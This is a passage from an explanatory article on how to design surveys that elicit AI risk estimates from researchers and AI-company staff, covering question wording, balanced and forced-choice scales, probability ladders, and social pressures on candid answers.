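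As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. They might change their answers less than the public did, since many had thought about extinction before the tournament. Both groups also predicted near-term events much better than the public, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy*, though that skill may not extend to one-in-a-million risks. Even a thousand-fold drop, far smaller than the public's, would turn the experts' median of 3% for extinction caused by AI into about 1 in 33,000.

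A company with 16 respondents can't divide them among six versions of a question. It can instead ask each person for an estimate, show them the reference events, ask again, and publish both answers. King and colleagues also put the question of interest before the vignettes. If an engineer writes 1% at first and one in a million after reading about lightning, the safety team can ask what changed and knows not to base a decision on either figure alone.

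## Rewording and reversing questions

A survey designer can change only the question and keep the answer format and examples fixed. Psychologists reverse half the statements in a scale to cancel acquiescence. Survey researchers give different people different wordings to see how much the wording affects the answers. Changing the wording has moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades.

### Reversing half the statements

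A balanced scale contains equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. Weijters and colleagues give "I feel sad" as an example of a reversed item in a questionnaire about happiness. Before adding up the answers, the analyst reverses the scores on the reversed items, so that on a scale from 1 to 5 an answer of y counts as 6 − y.

If a habit of agreeing adds an amount a to every answer, the score on an ordinary statement rises by a. The score on a reversed statement, normally 6 − y for an answer y, becomes 6 − (y + a), so it falls by a. With equal numbers of each, the two effects cancel in the total.

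In this invented example, an engineer rates two statements that describe problems with releases and two that deny them. A high total means a high level of worry.

| Statement | Considered opinion | Acquiescence | Midpoint responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| We release models too quickly. | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Our tests miss dangerous capabilities. | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| We take enough time before each release. (reversed) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
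| Our safeguards would stop a skilled attacker. (reversed) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total after flipping the reversed items** | **17** | **17** | **13** |

Agreeing a little too much with every statement leaves the total at 17. If all four statements had described problems, the same habit would have raised the total to 20.

Balancing doesn't correct midpoint responding. The engineer's 4s fall to 3, and the reversed item's 1 rises to 2, which after flipping is a fall from 5 to 4. Every item moves towards the neutral score of 3, so the shifts don't cancel out. Extreme responding has the same problem, except that scores move away from 3. Weijters and colleagues note that researchers can correct for extreme responding only statistically, after collecting the answers.

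The cancellation also fails near the ends of the scale. An engineer who gives the most worried answers possible chooses 5, 5, 1 and 1, which total 20 after the last two are reverse-scored. A habit of agreeing can't raise the 5s, but it can raise the 1s to 2s, which lowers the total to 18. On a balanced scale, acquiescence therefore makes the most worried people look less worried than they are.

A designer could apply the same idea to percentages by asking for the chance that an event will happen and, elsewhere on the form, for the chance that it won't. Averaging the first answer with 100% minus the second would cancel a habit of writing high numbers. But it would not cancel the pull to the middle that turned a belief of 1% into 5.9%. The same pull turns the opposite answer from 99% into 94.1%, and 100% − 94.1% is again 5.9%, so the two answers agree although both are wrong.

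### The cost of a misread statement

Many people answer a statement and its opposite in the same direction. Weijters and colleagues call this misresponse to reversed items and cite growing evidence that it is not simply acquiescence. Reversed items are harder to answer, and labeling only the ends of the scale makes them harder still because respondents have to work out what the boxes in between mean.

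If the engineer in the table skims "We take enough time before each release", takes it for another complaint and ticks 5 instead of 1, the total falls from 17 to 13. This one misreading causes as large an error as midpoint responding did across all four statements. Misreading a statement moves its score to the other side of the midpoint, so a few misreadings make the average look calmer in a mostly worried group and more worried in a mostly calm one.

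Writing a true opposite is also difficult. "This model could help an attacker" and "Our safeguards are sufficient" look like a reversed pair, but an engineer can agree with both if they believe that the model has the knowledge and that the safeguards keep it from users. An analyst who treated those answers as a contradiction would misread the engineer's view. In a short staff survey, clear questions that ask for a number probably use the space better than a balanced set of statements.

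### Three wordings of the extinction question

AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey supplied the concern ratings described earlier, randomly gave respondents one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years". The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues with the medians that Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists in *FAQ* (2025).

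| Cause or period in the question | People who answered | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any AI advances, next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from any AI advance. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. The doubling exaggerates the difference in answers because most people round, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of respondents answer at least 10%. That share differed by only four percentage points between the two wordings, which could be chance in samples of this size. The ten-point gap between the second and third wordings is too large to be chance.

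Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was again 5%. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to this assumption in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and declined to take part. Under this assumption, a researcher who gives the machines a 50% chance of ever existing could answer 5% for a bad outcome while putting the overall risk from them at 2.5%. But the three extinction questions did not include this assumption, and their medians were no lower.

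Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The second of the three wordings did name a broad mechanism, and it received the highest median estimate. Adding detail to a question therefore doesn't guarantee a more sober answer, perhaps because a stated cause makes an outcome easier to imagine.

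Grace also acknowledges that "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers two outcomes, and that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between them. Some wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind, so reporting the answers as the risk of extinction can mislead.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave half the respondents three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. It gave the other half three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability that the milestone would arrive within each. Both halves were describing the same curve of probability over time.

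The 50% point was 17 years away in the first half's answers and 34 years away in the second half's. The second format had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap is not a chance result of one sample.

A pull towards 50% is an unlikely explanation, because it doesn't change a person's 50% date. Someone who believes that the chance within 20 years is exactly 50% will write 50% with or without the pull. The listed periods may matter more. Respondents who are shown 10, 20 and 50 years may take waits of that length to be sensible, whereas respondents who fill in the years themselves can write 5.

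Between 2022 and 2023 the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, which is less than the 17-year gap between question formats. If AI Impacts had asked for probabilities in one survey and for years in the next, readers could not have told whether the forecast moved because opinions had changed or because the question format had. It used the same mixture of formats both times, so a change of format does not explain the shift. Even the 2023 format that produced the later forecast gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

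### Every task against every occupation

A different group of 774 respondents forecast when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys that AI Impacts has published.

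Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, perhaps because a surgeon or a teacher does more than a list of tasks would capture. The questions also differed in ways unrelated to their definitions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations.

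AI Impacts also estimated a date by a third method, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human level during their time in it and extrapolating that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question and far from the 93 years from the occupation question. This supports the earlier date somewhat, though the same people supplied both sets of answers. The forecasts are now three years old, but the size of the gaps between them is still useful to survey designers.

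Rewording a question doesn't always change the answers. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the 2023 respondents saw four examples of such research and half saw the same four plus a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The extra example made no difference to the answers.

Grace wrote in October 2025 that AI Impacts had rerun the survey in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. The results do not seem to have appeared, so the 2023 survey remains the latest in the series with published results.

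### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their answers ranged widely, and only 3% named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

| Most worrying thing | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
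| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

The 3% is a share of people and AI Impacts' 5% is a probability, so the first does not refute the second. If a hundred researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about misinformation, which they thought certain, the open question would show 0% of them putting extinction first, and the probability question would show a median of 5%. If they instead all gave extinction a 0.1% chance but considered it so terrible that it worried them more than anything else, the figures would be 100% and 0.1%.

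In AI Impacts' concern ratings, false information ranked first, and a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because of badly set goals was not among the top five. The two groups of researchers seem to agree about what deserves most concern, and the surveys differ mainly in whether they also asked for a probability of the worst case.

An open question avoids suggesting an answer, but researchers then have to sort the replies. One member of the London team sorted a tenth of them into provisional categories. The team refined these, then coded all 3,718 answers under 51 headings, with up to three per answer. "Alignment and control" and "existential risk" were separate headings, although someone worried about losing control of AI might mean either. Merging them would still give a small minority, between 4% and 7%, depending on how many answers carried both labels.

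*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a web page from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey's open question about the biggest worry can't support that conclusion, because someone who names jobs may also be seriously concerned about extinction. The page is more justified in presenting the answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

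### Each team's case against the other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides their diversity and uncertainty. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The criticism about diversity applies to headlines that quote only the median, but less to the survey itself, which asked each person for three points on a probability curve and found that 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

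Grace agrees that the forecasts are not highly reliable but defends asking for them. Many people had assumed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough guesses show that to be false. Also, policies rest on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes those guesses down.

The teams also disagree about whose sample is better. Grace contrasts AI Impacts' 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both London figures are correct. The team invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who entered an answer, so the fair comparison is with 7.6%, which is about half as high. Grace also criticised the London team for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. The team says it kept only people who had ticked a consent box.

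A low response rate matters if worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts left risk out of its invitation and paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Most convincingly, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who reported having thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People especially interested in the topic therefore did not produce the result, though this comparison doesn't cover people who never opened the survey.

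Asking what people want is different from asking what they expect or fear. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but the two percentages do not measure by how much, because the 2023 question concerned AI progress in general and offered five speeds with no option to stop.

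### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the extinction tournament described earlier, also surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), presents forecasts of AI's abilities, adoption and effects. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then asked what percentage of panel members would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for actual progress.

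FRI initially reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on an online forum pointed out that the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than given a probability.

- Ada thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will.
- Ben is certain that progress will fall between "moderate" and "rapid", and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

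Ada's average prediction is 0.23 × 100% = 23%, and Ben's is also 23%, but Ada thinks a unanimous verdict of "rapid" is quite possible, while Ben rules it out. If Ada reported the single most likely result instead of the average, she would write 0%. The predicted vote share equals the probability only if the panel will agree on what happened and the forecaster reports an average.

FRI initially misreported the result and has since changed the wording. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI asked experts to predict the panel's votes because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly. It can count the votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions, which gives the experts a reason to answer carefully, but the resulting number is easy to misread.

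Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. In the slowest one, AI already handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and people who expected less had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean the "slow" answers combine very different expectations, much as Anthropic's lowest box combined 1% with 45%.

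### Split ballots and paraphrased repeats

Most of the evidence about AI Impacts' wording comes from split-ballot experiments, which assign respondents to different versions of a question at random. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the version they received. The task and occupation questions show the method's main weakness. They differed in definition, instructions and preceding questions, so the gap between their results can't be traced to any one of these. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time, which takes more versions and more respondents.

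The number of people sets the size of the effect that a researcher can find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two shares near one half, at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 3.9 / d²

people. A four-point difference like the one between the first two extinction wordings needs about 2,450 in each group, and a 20-point difference needs about 100. A company with 100 respondents, 50 per version, would reliably notice only a difference of 28 points or more.

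Smaller companies can ask each person the same thing twice in different words. AI Impacts did a version of this, with each respondent answering both the question about good and bad outcomes and one of the extinction questions. The medians were close, but that doesn't show that individuals were consistent, so the analyst has to compare each person's two answers. If three people answer 1%, 5% and 20% to one question and 20%, 5% and 1% to the other, the median is 5% both times, even though two of the three changed their answers by a factor of 20.

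When a question is repeated in different words, a respondent who remembers the first answer may give it again to appear consistent, and one who is asked a month later may have learned something in between. Placing the two questions far apart on the same form and changing the kind of answer helps. An engineer could first give the probability that a model will be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and later the date by which a model is as likely as not to have that ability. If the answers are 10% and six weeks from now, they contradict each other, and the safety team can ask why.

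Neither method can show which wording produces accurate answers. AI Impacts' respondents gave 17 years on one form and 34 on the other, and averaging the two only gives a compromise. Different wordings may also agree because they share a bias. Grace describes the 5% median as robust because several versions of the question produced it, but all of them asked for a percentage. If that format biases answers, for example by pulling them towards 50%, the bias would affect every version, and FRI's far lower answers in the 1-in-X format are a reason to suspect that it does. Grace doubts this explanation, because researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. Repeating the six-version experiment described earlier with researchers as respondents would test both views.

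## Forced choices and comparisons between risks

The rewordings described so far still asked respondents for a rating, a year or a percentage. A forced choice instead makes them pick or rank options, with no neutral answer. The term covers formats with quite different purposes. The simplest is an ordinary rating scale without its middle category. Personality tests use blocks of statements that sound equally desirable, from which people pick the one that fits them best. A risk survey can also ask which of two events is more likely, and if one of them has a known chance, the answer puts a limit on the respondent's probability for the other.

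### Removing the middle category

Experts disagree about whether rating scales should have a middle category. In University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Leonard Simms calls six options "the magic number", partly because an even number makes it harder for respondents to avoid taking a side. Wetzel and colleagues also think an even number may be advisable, because it rules out midpoint responding. But people who would have chosen the middle must then choose another option, and whether that improves the data depends on why they wanted the middle.

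In *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014), interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. They then asked anyone who answered "neither/nor" whether they held a view in the middle or had no opinion.

| Question | No opinion | A view in the middle | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
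| European Commission | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Nanotechnology | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Genetically modified food | 69% | 26% | 5% |

Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose obscure subjects, so the share of people with no opinion would probably be lower on familiar ones. People who hid a "don't know" in the middle category reported more interest in the subject than those who admitted it straight away. Sturgis and colleagues think that interested people are embarrassed to have no opinion. If so, the habit may be common among AI developers' staff, who are supposed to know about the risks of their own models. Printing a "don't know" option did not reduce the number of people who chose "neither/nor".

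Removing the middle category makes these people agree or disagree. Suppose that 100 engineers rate the statement "Our safeguards would stop a skilled attacker", and 30 agree, 40 disagree and 30 choose the middle. Without a middle category, 45 would agree if those 30 split evenly. If 20 of them agreed, the company could report that half its engineers trust the safeguards, although only 30 of the 100 agreed when they could choose the middle. Sturgis and colleagues review older experiments with conflicting results on whether the split is even. In the Belgian product survey described earlier, agreement was much higher on scales without a midpoint.

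Wang and Krosnick compared rating scales with and without a middle category in six telephone surveys. Omitting the middle category lowered data quality for some kinds of question and never raised it for questions that run from none to a lot, as most questions about the size of a risk do. Sturgis and colleagues recommend keeping the middle category and following it with a question about what the respondent meant. In a staff survey, this adds one line, and only for people who choose the middle.

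### Picking from matched statements

Psychologists have used matched blocks since the 1940s, mainly in tests for job applicants. An applicant who sees "I am careful over detail" on a rating scale knows to agree. If the applicant must instead choose whether that statement or "I enjoy working with others" is truer, they can't claim both, and neither is obviously the better answer. The format also rules out acquiescence, since respondents can't agree with every statement.

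A staff survey could ask engineers to choose between "Our tests miss some dangerous capabilities" and "We leave too little time for review before a release". Both are criticisms, so every engineer has to criticise the company, even one who thinks the tests are good and the reviews thorough. The safety team can't tell this engineer's answer from that of a colleague who thinks both are terrible.

Traditional scoring made this problem worse. In a block of four statements, the one a person ranks highest earns two points, the lowest earns none, and the other two earn one each, so everyone gets four points per block. A person can score high on one trait only by scoring low on another. If the scores on three traits have equal variance, the average correlation between them is always −0.5, however the traits are actually related.

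### Thurstone's model of a choice

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to get from choices to distances. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that each thing a person judges has a typical value for them, but that their impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. They choose whichever seems greater at that moment. In the simplest version, all impressions vary equally and independently, and the chance of choosing A over B is

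P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √2)

S_A and S_B are the typical values, measured in standard deviations of an impression, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the values are equal, each risk has a 50% chance of being chosen. The risk with the higher value has a 76% chance if the gap is 1 and a 92% chance if the gap is 2.

Suppose 100 employees compare three risks. 76 employees think the theft of a model is more likely than an AI-written computer worm, and 76 think the worm is more likely than an AI-assisted biological attack. Each gap is then 1, so the gap between theft and the biological attack is 2, and about 92 employees should think theft is more likely. If only 80 do, one of the assumptions is wrong. Thurstone developed the law for one person who makes the same comparison many times, and thought the law was safe to use for a group unless prejudice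 splits the group. A company might be such a group if its security and product teams see risks very differently.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, applied the law to matched blocks. In their model, the value of a statement depends on the respondent's traits, so the chance of picking one statement over another is

P = Φ((m + a × θ₁ − b × θ₂) / s)

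θ₁ and θ₂ are the person's levels on the two traits, a and b are how strongly the statements reflect them, m is the difference in the statements' general appeal, and s is the amount of noise. Take m = 0 and s = 1. If a and b are both 1, a person one unit above average on both traits picks the first statement half the time, and so does a person three units above average on both. If b is only 0.5, the first person picks it 69% of the time and the second 93%. Statements of unequal strength therefore reveal something about the level as well as the order, given enough of them. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares tried their model on a workplace questionnaire with 128 statements, and its scores did not have the built-in negative correlations.

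The levels in this model are relative to other respondents. The safety team could use them to place an engineer among the most worried tenth of the staff, but not to learn whether that engineer thinks the chance of an attack is 1% or 20%.

### How much faking the format prevents

Researchers measure faking by comparing the scores of people who have a reason to impress with those of people who don't. They usually report the difference as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow, put d at only 0.06 for forced-choice personality tests, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Faking raised scores less when the statements in a block were equally desirable, and more on traits that mattered for the job.

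The overall figure is probably too low. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, point out that one study of military recruits supplied more than 120,000 of the participants. Its supposedly honest group took the test alongside real selection tests and did not know it was only for research, so both groups may have been trying to impress. In Martínez and Salgado's own analysis, job applicants barely inflated four of the five main personality traits. But they inflated conscientiousness, the trait that best predicts performance at work, by d = 0.35, close to the average of 0.37 for ordinary rating scales.

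Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, made a fairer comparison by including only studies that used matched versions of both formats. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 and rating-scale scores by 0.75. For traits that the situation made desirable, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. Forced choice therefore removed somewhat less than half of the faking.

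Cao (2016), in *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*, found a similar weakness in questionnaires about career interests. Among 1,559 people in a study that induced faking, forced choice reduced exaggeration of interests unrelated to the target job but not of the interest that matched it. Staff who rate their own company's model are in much the same position, because they usually know which answer the release depends on.

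*Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* explains that matching statements on desirability also requires respondents to agree about which statements are desirable. At an AI developer, one team may admire colleagues who raise alarms while another prefers those who ship on time. Two statements that are equally desirable on average across the company could then differ in desirability within each team.

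Bäckström and Björklund (2023), in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, argue that forced choice keeps the distortion that comes from wanting to look good. They used people's real rating-scale answers to simulate the choices the same people would have made, and the choices gave much the same information as the ratings when there were enough items of mixed direction. But because the choices were calculated from the ratings, any exaggeration in the ratings would carry over. The simulation can't show how people would answer real forced-choice items.

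### Whether response styles disappear

A forced-choice test has no midpoint, endpoints or "agree" option, so response styles can't affect its scores directly. To investigate what these styles reflect, *Response Styles and Personality Traits* (He, Bartram and colleagues) compares forced-choice personality scores from 113,480 working adults in 39 countries with measures of response style from separate international surveys. Countries with more extreme and socially desirable responding, and less use of the midpoint, scored higher on competitiveness and lower on modesty. The paper concludes that response styles partly express personality, so correcting for them would remove real differences between people.

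The study compares countries, so it can't show that an individual engineer who ticks the ends of a scale is competitive. The adults also took the test for selection or staff development at work, so some of the link could come from a shared wish to impress. Still, the study supports the earlier warning about subtracting style scores. A forced choice doesn't need that correction, because it doesn't use a rating scale.

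### The same order at very different levels

The main limitation of comparisons for safety decisions is that they don't show how high respondents think each risk is. In this invented example, two engineers hold very different beliefs about three risks over the next three years.

| Risk | Engineer A | Engineer B | Rank for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | 30% | 0.03% | 1 |
| AI-written computer worm | 10% | 0.01% | 2 |
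| AI-assisted biological attack | 3% | 0.003% | 3 |

A and B rank the three risks identically, although A thinks each is a thousand times as likely as B does. If all three risks became ten times as likely next year, neither ranking would change. Thurstone's distances don't show how likely the risks are either, because the origin of his scale is, as he notes, arbitrary. Values of 2, 1 and 0 fit the choices as well as 102, 101 and 100. The gaps between values measure how reliably people tell two risks apart, and 76 employees in 100 might judge one risk more likely than another whether it was twice as likely or fifty times as likely.

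Rankings are useful for deciding which risk should get the next reviewer, because that depends only on the order, but they are not enough for deciding whether to release a model, which depends on how large the risk is.

### Choosing between an event and a draw

A comparison can reveal how likely a respondent thinks an event is if the other side has a known probability. Suppose the event is an attack using the company's model that kills at least one person by the end of 2029. The form describes a bag of 10 balls, one of them red, and asks whether the attack or drawing the red ball on one try is more likely. It then repeats the question with 100 balls and with 1,000, again with one red. This series of questions is a probability ladder, and each draw is a rung.

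One engineer answers as follows.

| Chance of the draw | Likelier, according to the engineer | What follows for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | The draw | Below 10% |
| 1 in 100 | The draw | Below 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The attack | Above 0.1% |

The engineer's probability lies between 0.1% and 1%. A further choice against a draw of 1 in 300 would roughly halve that interval on a logarithmic scale. If the engineer thinks the attack is more likely than that draw, the probability is between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. The engineer never has to write a number. Two people who put the probability at 1% and 45% would have ticked the same box on Anthropic's form, but they would give different answers on the first rung.

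It is better to ask the engineer which event is more likely than to ask which one they would rather bet on. Many people prefer betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones, so they may choose the draw even when they think the attack is just as likely. They may also dislike the idea of winning money from a death.

Now suppose that ten engineers climb down the same ladder.

| Chance of the draw | Attack likelier | Draw likelier |
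|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 3 |

The median of the ten beliefs lies between the fifth and sixth highest. Three people put the attack's probability above 1 in 100 and seven put it above 1 in 1,000, so the fifth and sixth are both between those values. To narrow this down, we can use the form to ask the four people in that interval to compare the attack with a draw that has a 1 in 300 chance. If one thinks the attack is likelier and three choose the draw, four of the ten are above 1 in 300, so the median is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 300.

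The mean is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 1.2% to 12.4%, mostly because the one person above 10% could have an estimate as high as 100%. If that person thinks the attack is less likely than a coin landing on heads, the highest possible mean falls to 7.4%. One extra question for the most worried person therefore narrows the range of the mean more than several extra questions for everyone else.

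### What a ladder costs

Asking about three rungs for each of eight risks takes 24 questions, whereas one blank box per risk takes only eight. Comparing every pair of risks would add 28. Ranking the risks once is quicker and prevents the circular answers that separate pairs allow, such as putting theft above the worm, the worm above the biological attack and the biological attack above theft. The ranking can also reduce the number of rung questions, because if an engineer puts the top risk below 1 in 100, the other seven must also be below 1 in 100.

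People will also sometimes choose wrongly when a draw's probability is close to the one they believe. Thurstone's model gives a rough estimate of how often. Suppose an engineer believes the chance of the attack is 1 in 200, and the engineer's comparisons vary with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The engineer would wrongly call the attack likelier than a 1 in 100 draw 27% of the time, and wrongly call it less likely than a 1 in 1,000 draw 8% of the time. If the answers are independent, all three are right only about two times in three. But they contradict each other only about one time in forty, as when someone says the attack is likelier than 1 in 100 but less likely than 1 in 1,000, so consistent answers are weak evidence of accuracy.

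A form that starts at 1 in 100 and picks each next rung from the previous answer is shorter, but it hides even those few contradictions. An engineer who answers the first question wrongly goes up to the 1 in 10 rung, correctly chooses the draw, and ends up between 1% and 10% with no sign of the mistake. Asking about a few rungs twice, in a mixed order, would reveal how much each person wavers.

The lowest rung can anchor the answers, as the rarest events on FRI's list of examples seem to have done. The starting point may also matter, because someone who starts at 1 in 10 and chooses the draw three times may keep choosing it out of habit, making the estimate too low, while someone who starts at the bottom may keep choosing the attack, making it too high. The company can start half the staff at each end and publish both results, with a caution that a difference between small groups may be due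 to chance.

A ladder also lacks matched options, so anyone who wants to please a manager can see that the draw is the reassuring answer and choose it every time.

The evidence on faking comes from tests of personality and interests. None of those studies asked people for a probability or tested whether a ladder gives better-calibrated estimates than a blank box. Until someone tests this, a company could put both on the same form and ask staff about contradictions, such as when an engineer writes 5% in the box but rates the attack as less likely than a 1 in 100 draw on the ladder.

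## Social pressure on staff and ways to protect candid answers

An employee who thinks a risk is 10% can write 2% in any response format. Whether they do so depends on which answer managers and colleagues would approve of, and on whether those people could find out who gave it. An employer's expectations can push estimates up or down, as described earlier, but no published experiment seems to have measured either effect at an AI developer. The evidence consists of public statements, interviews and news reports, from which distortion in survey answers can only be inferred.

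### What a high estimate can cost

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post accusing AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic was weeks from its first public share sale, which could have valued it at $2 trillion. The Information said in *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* that the warning could complicate the sale.

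Employees who own shares have a reason to hope that staff estimates come out low. The reports show that a high figure was commercially awkward, but not that anyone at Anthropic lowered an estimate because of it, and Hubinger clearly did not.

Releases create a similar pressure. The staff who answered Anthropic's February survey knew what it was for, so they knew that a high answer might create work for colleagues. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold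 back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, almost all unnamed, who had chosen to talk to a reporter. Their accounts show that the fear exists inside these companies, but not how common it is. People who distrust their executives might give them lower risk estimates, but this is a guess, and some might give higher ones as a protest.

The most serious risk for staff who speak candidly is losing their jobs. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The two sides disagree about why, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them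 for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement.

An outsider can't tell which account is right, but either could make staff less candid. A colleague who believes the researchers may become more guarded, and so may one who believes OpenAI but isn't sure what counts as sensitive information.

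### What a low estimate can cost

In August and September 2025 Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about the automation of AI research, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left one, and nine academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that all the company researchers described regular internal discussion of AI that improves itself. One said that leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. An academic said that anyone raising the same ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

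The same opinion can therefore be respectable in one workplace and embarrassing in another. But the interviews don't show that social pressure caused the difference in opinion. Company researchers also said they had watched from the inside as sceptical arguments failed, and that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. First-hand evidence, recruitment and conformity would all make company staff more worried than academics. The sample can't separate these explanations, because Field and colleagues did not choose people at random and 157 of the 182 researchers they invited did not take part.

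Leaders' public statements may also make a high figure feel normal. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". An Anthropic employee who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% might worry about seeming naive, even though that estimate doesn't contradict Amodei's, which covers more outcomes than extinction.

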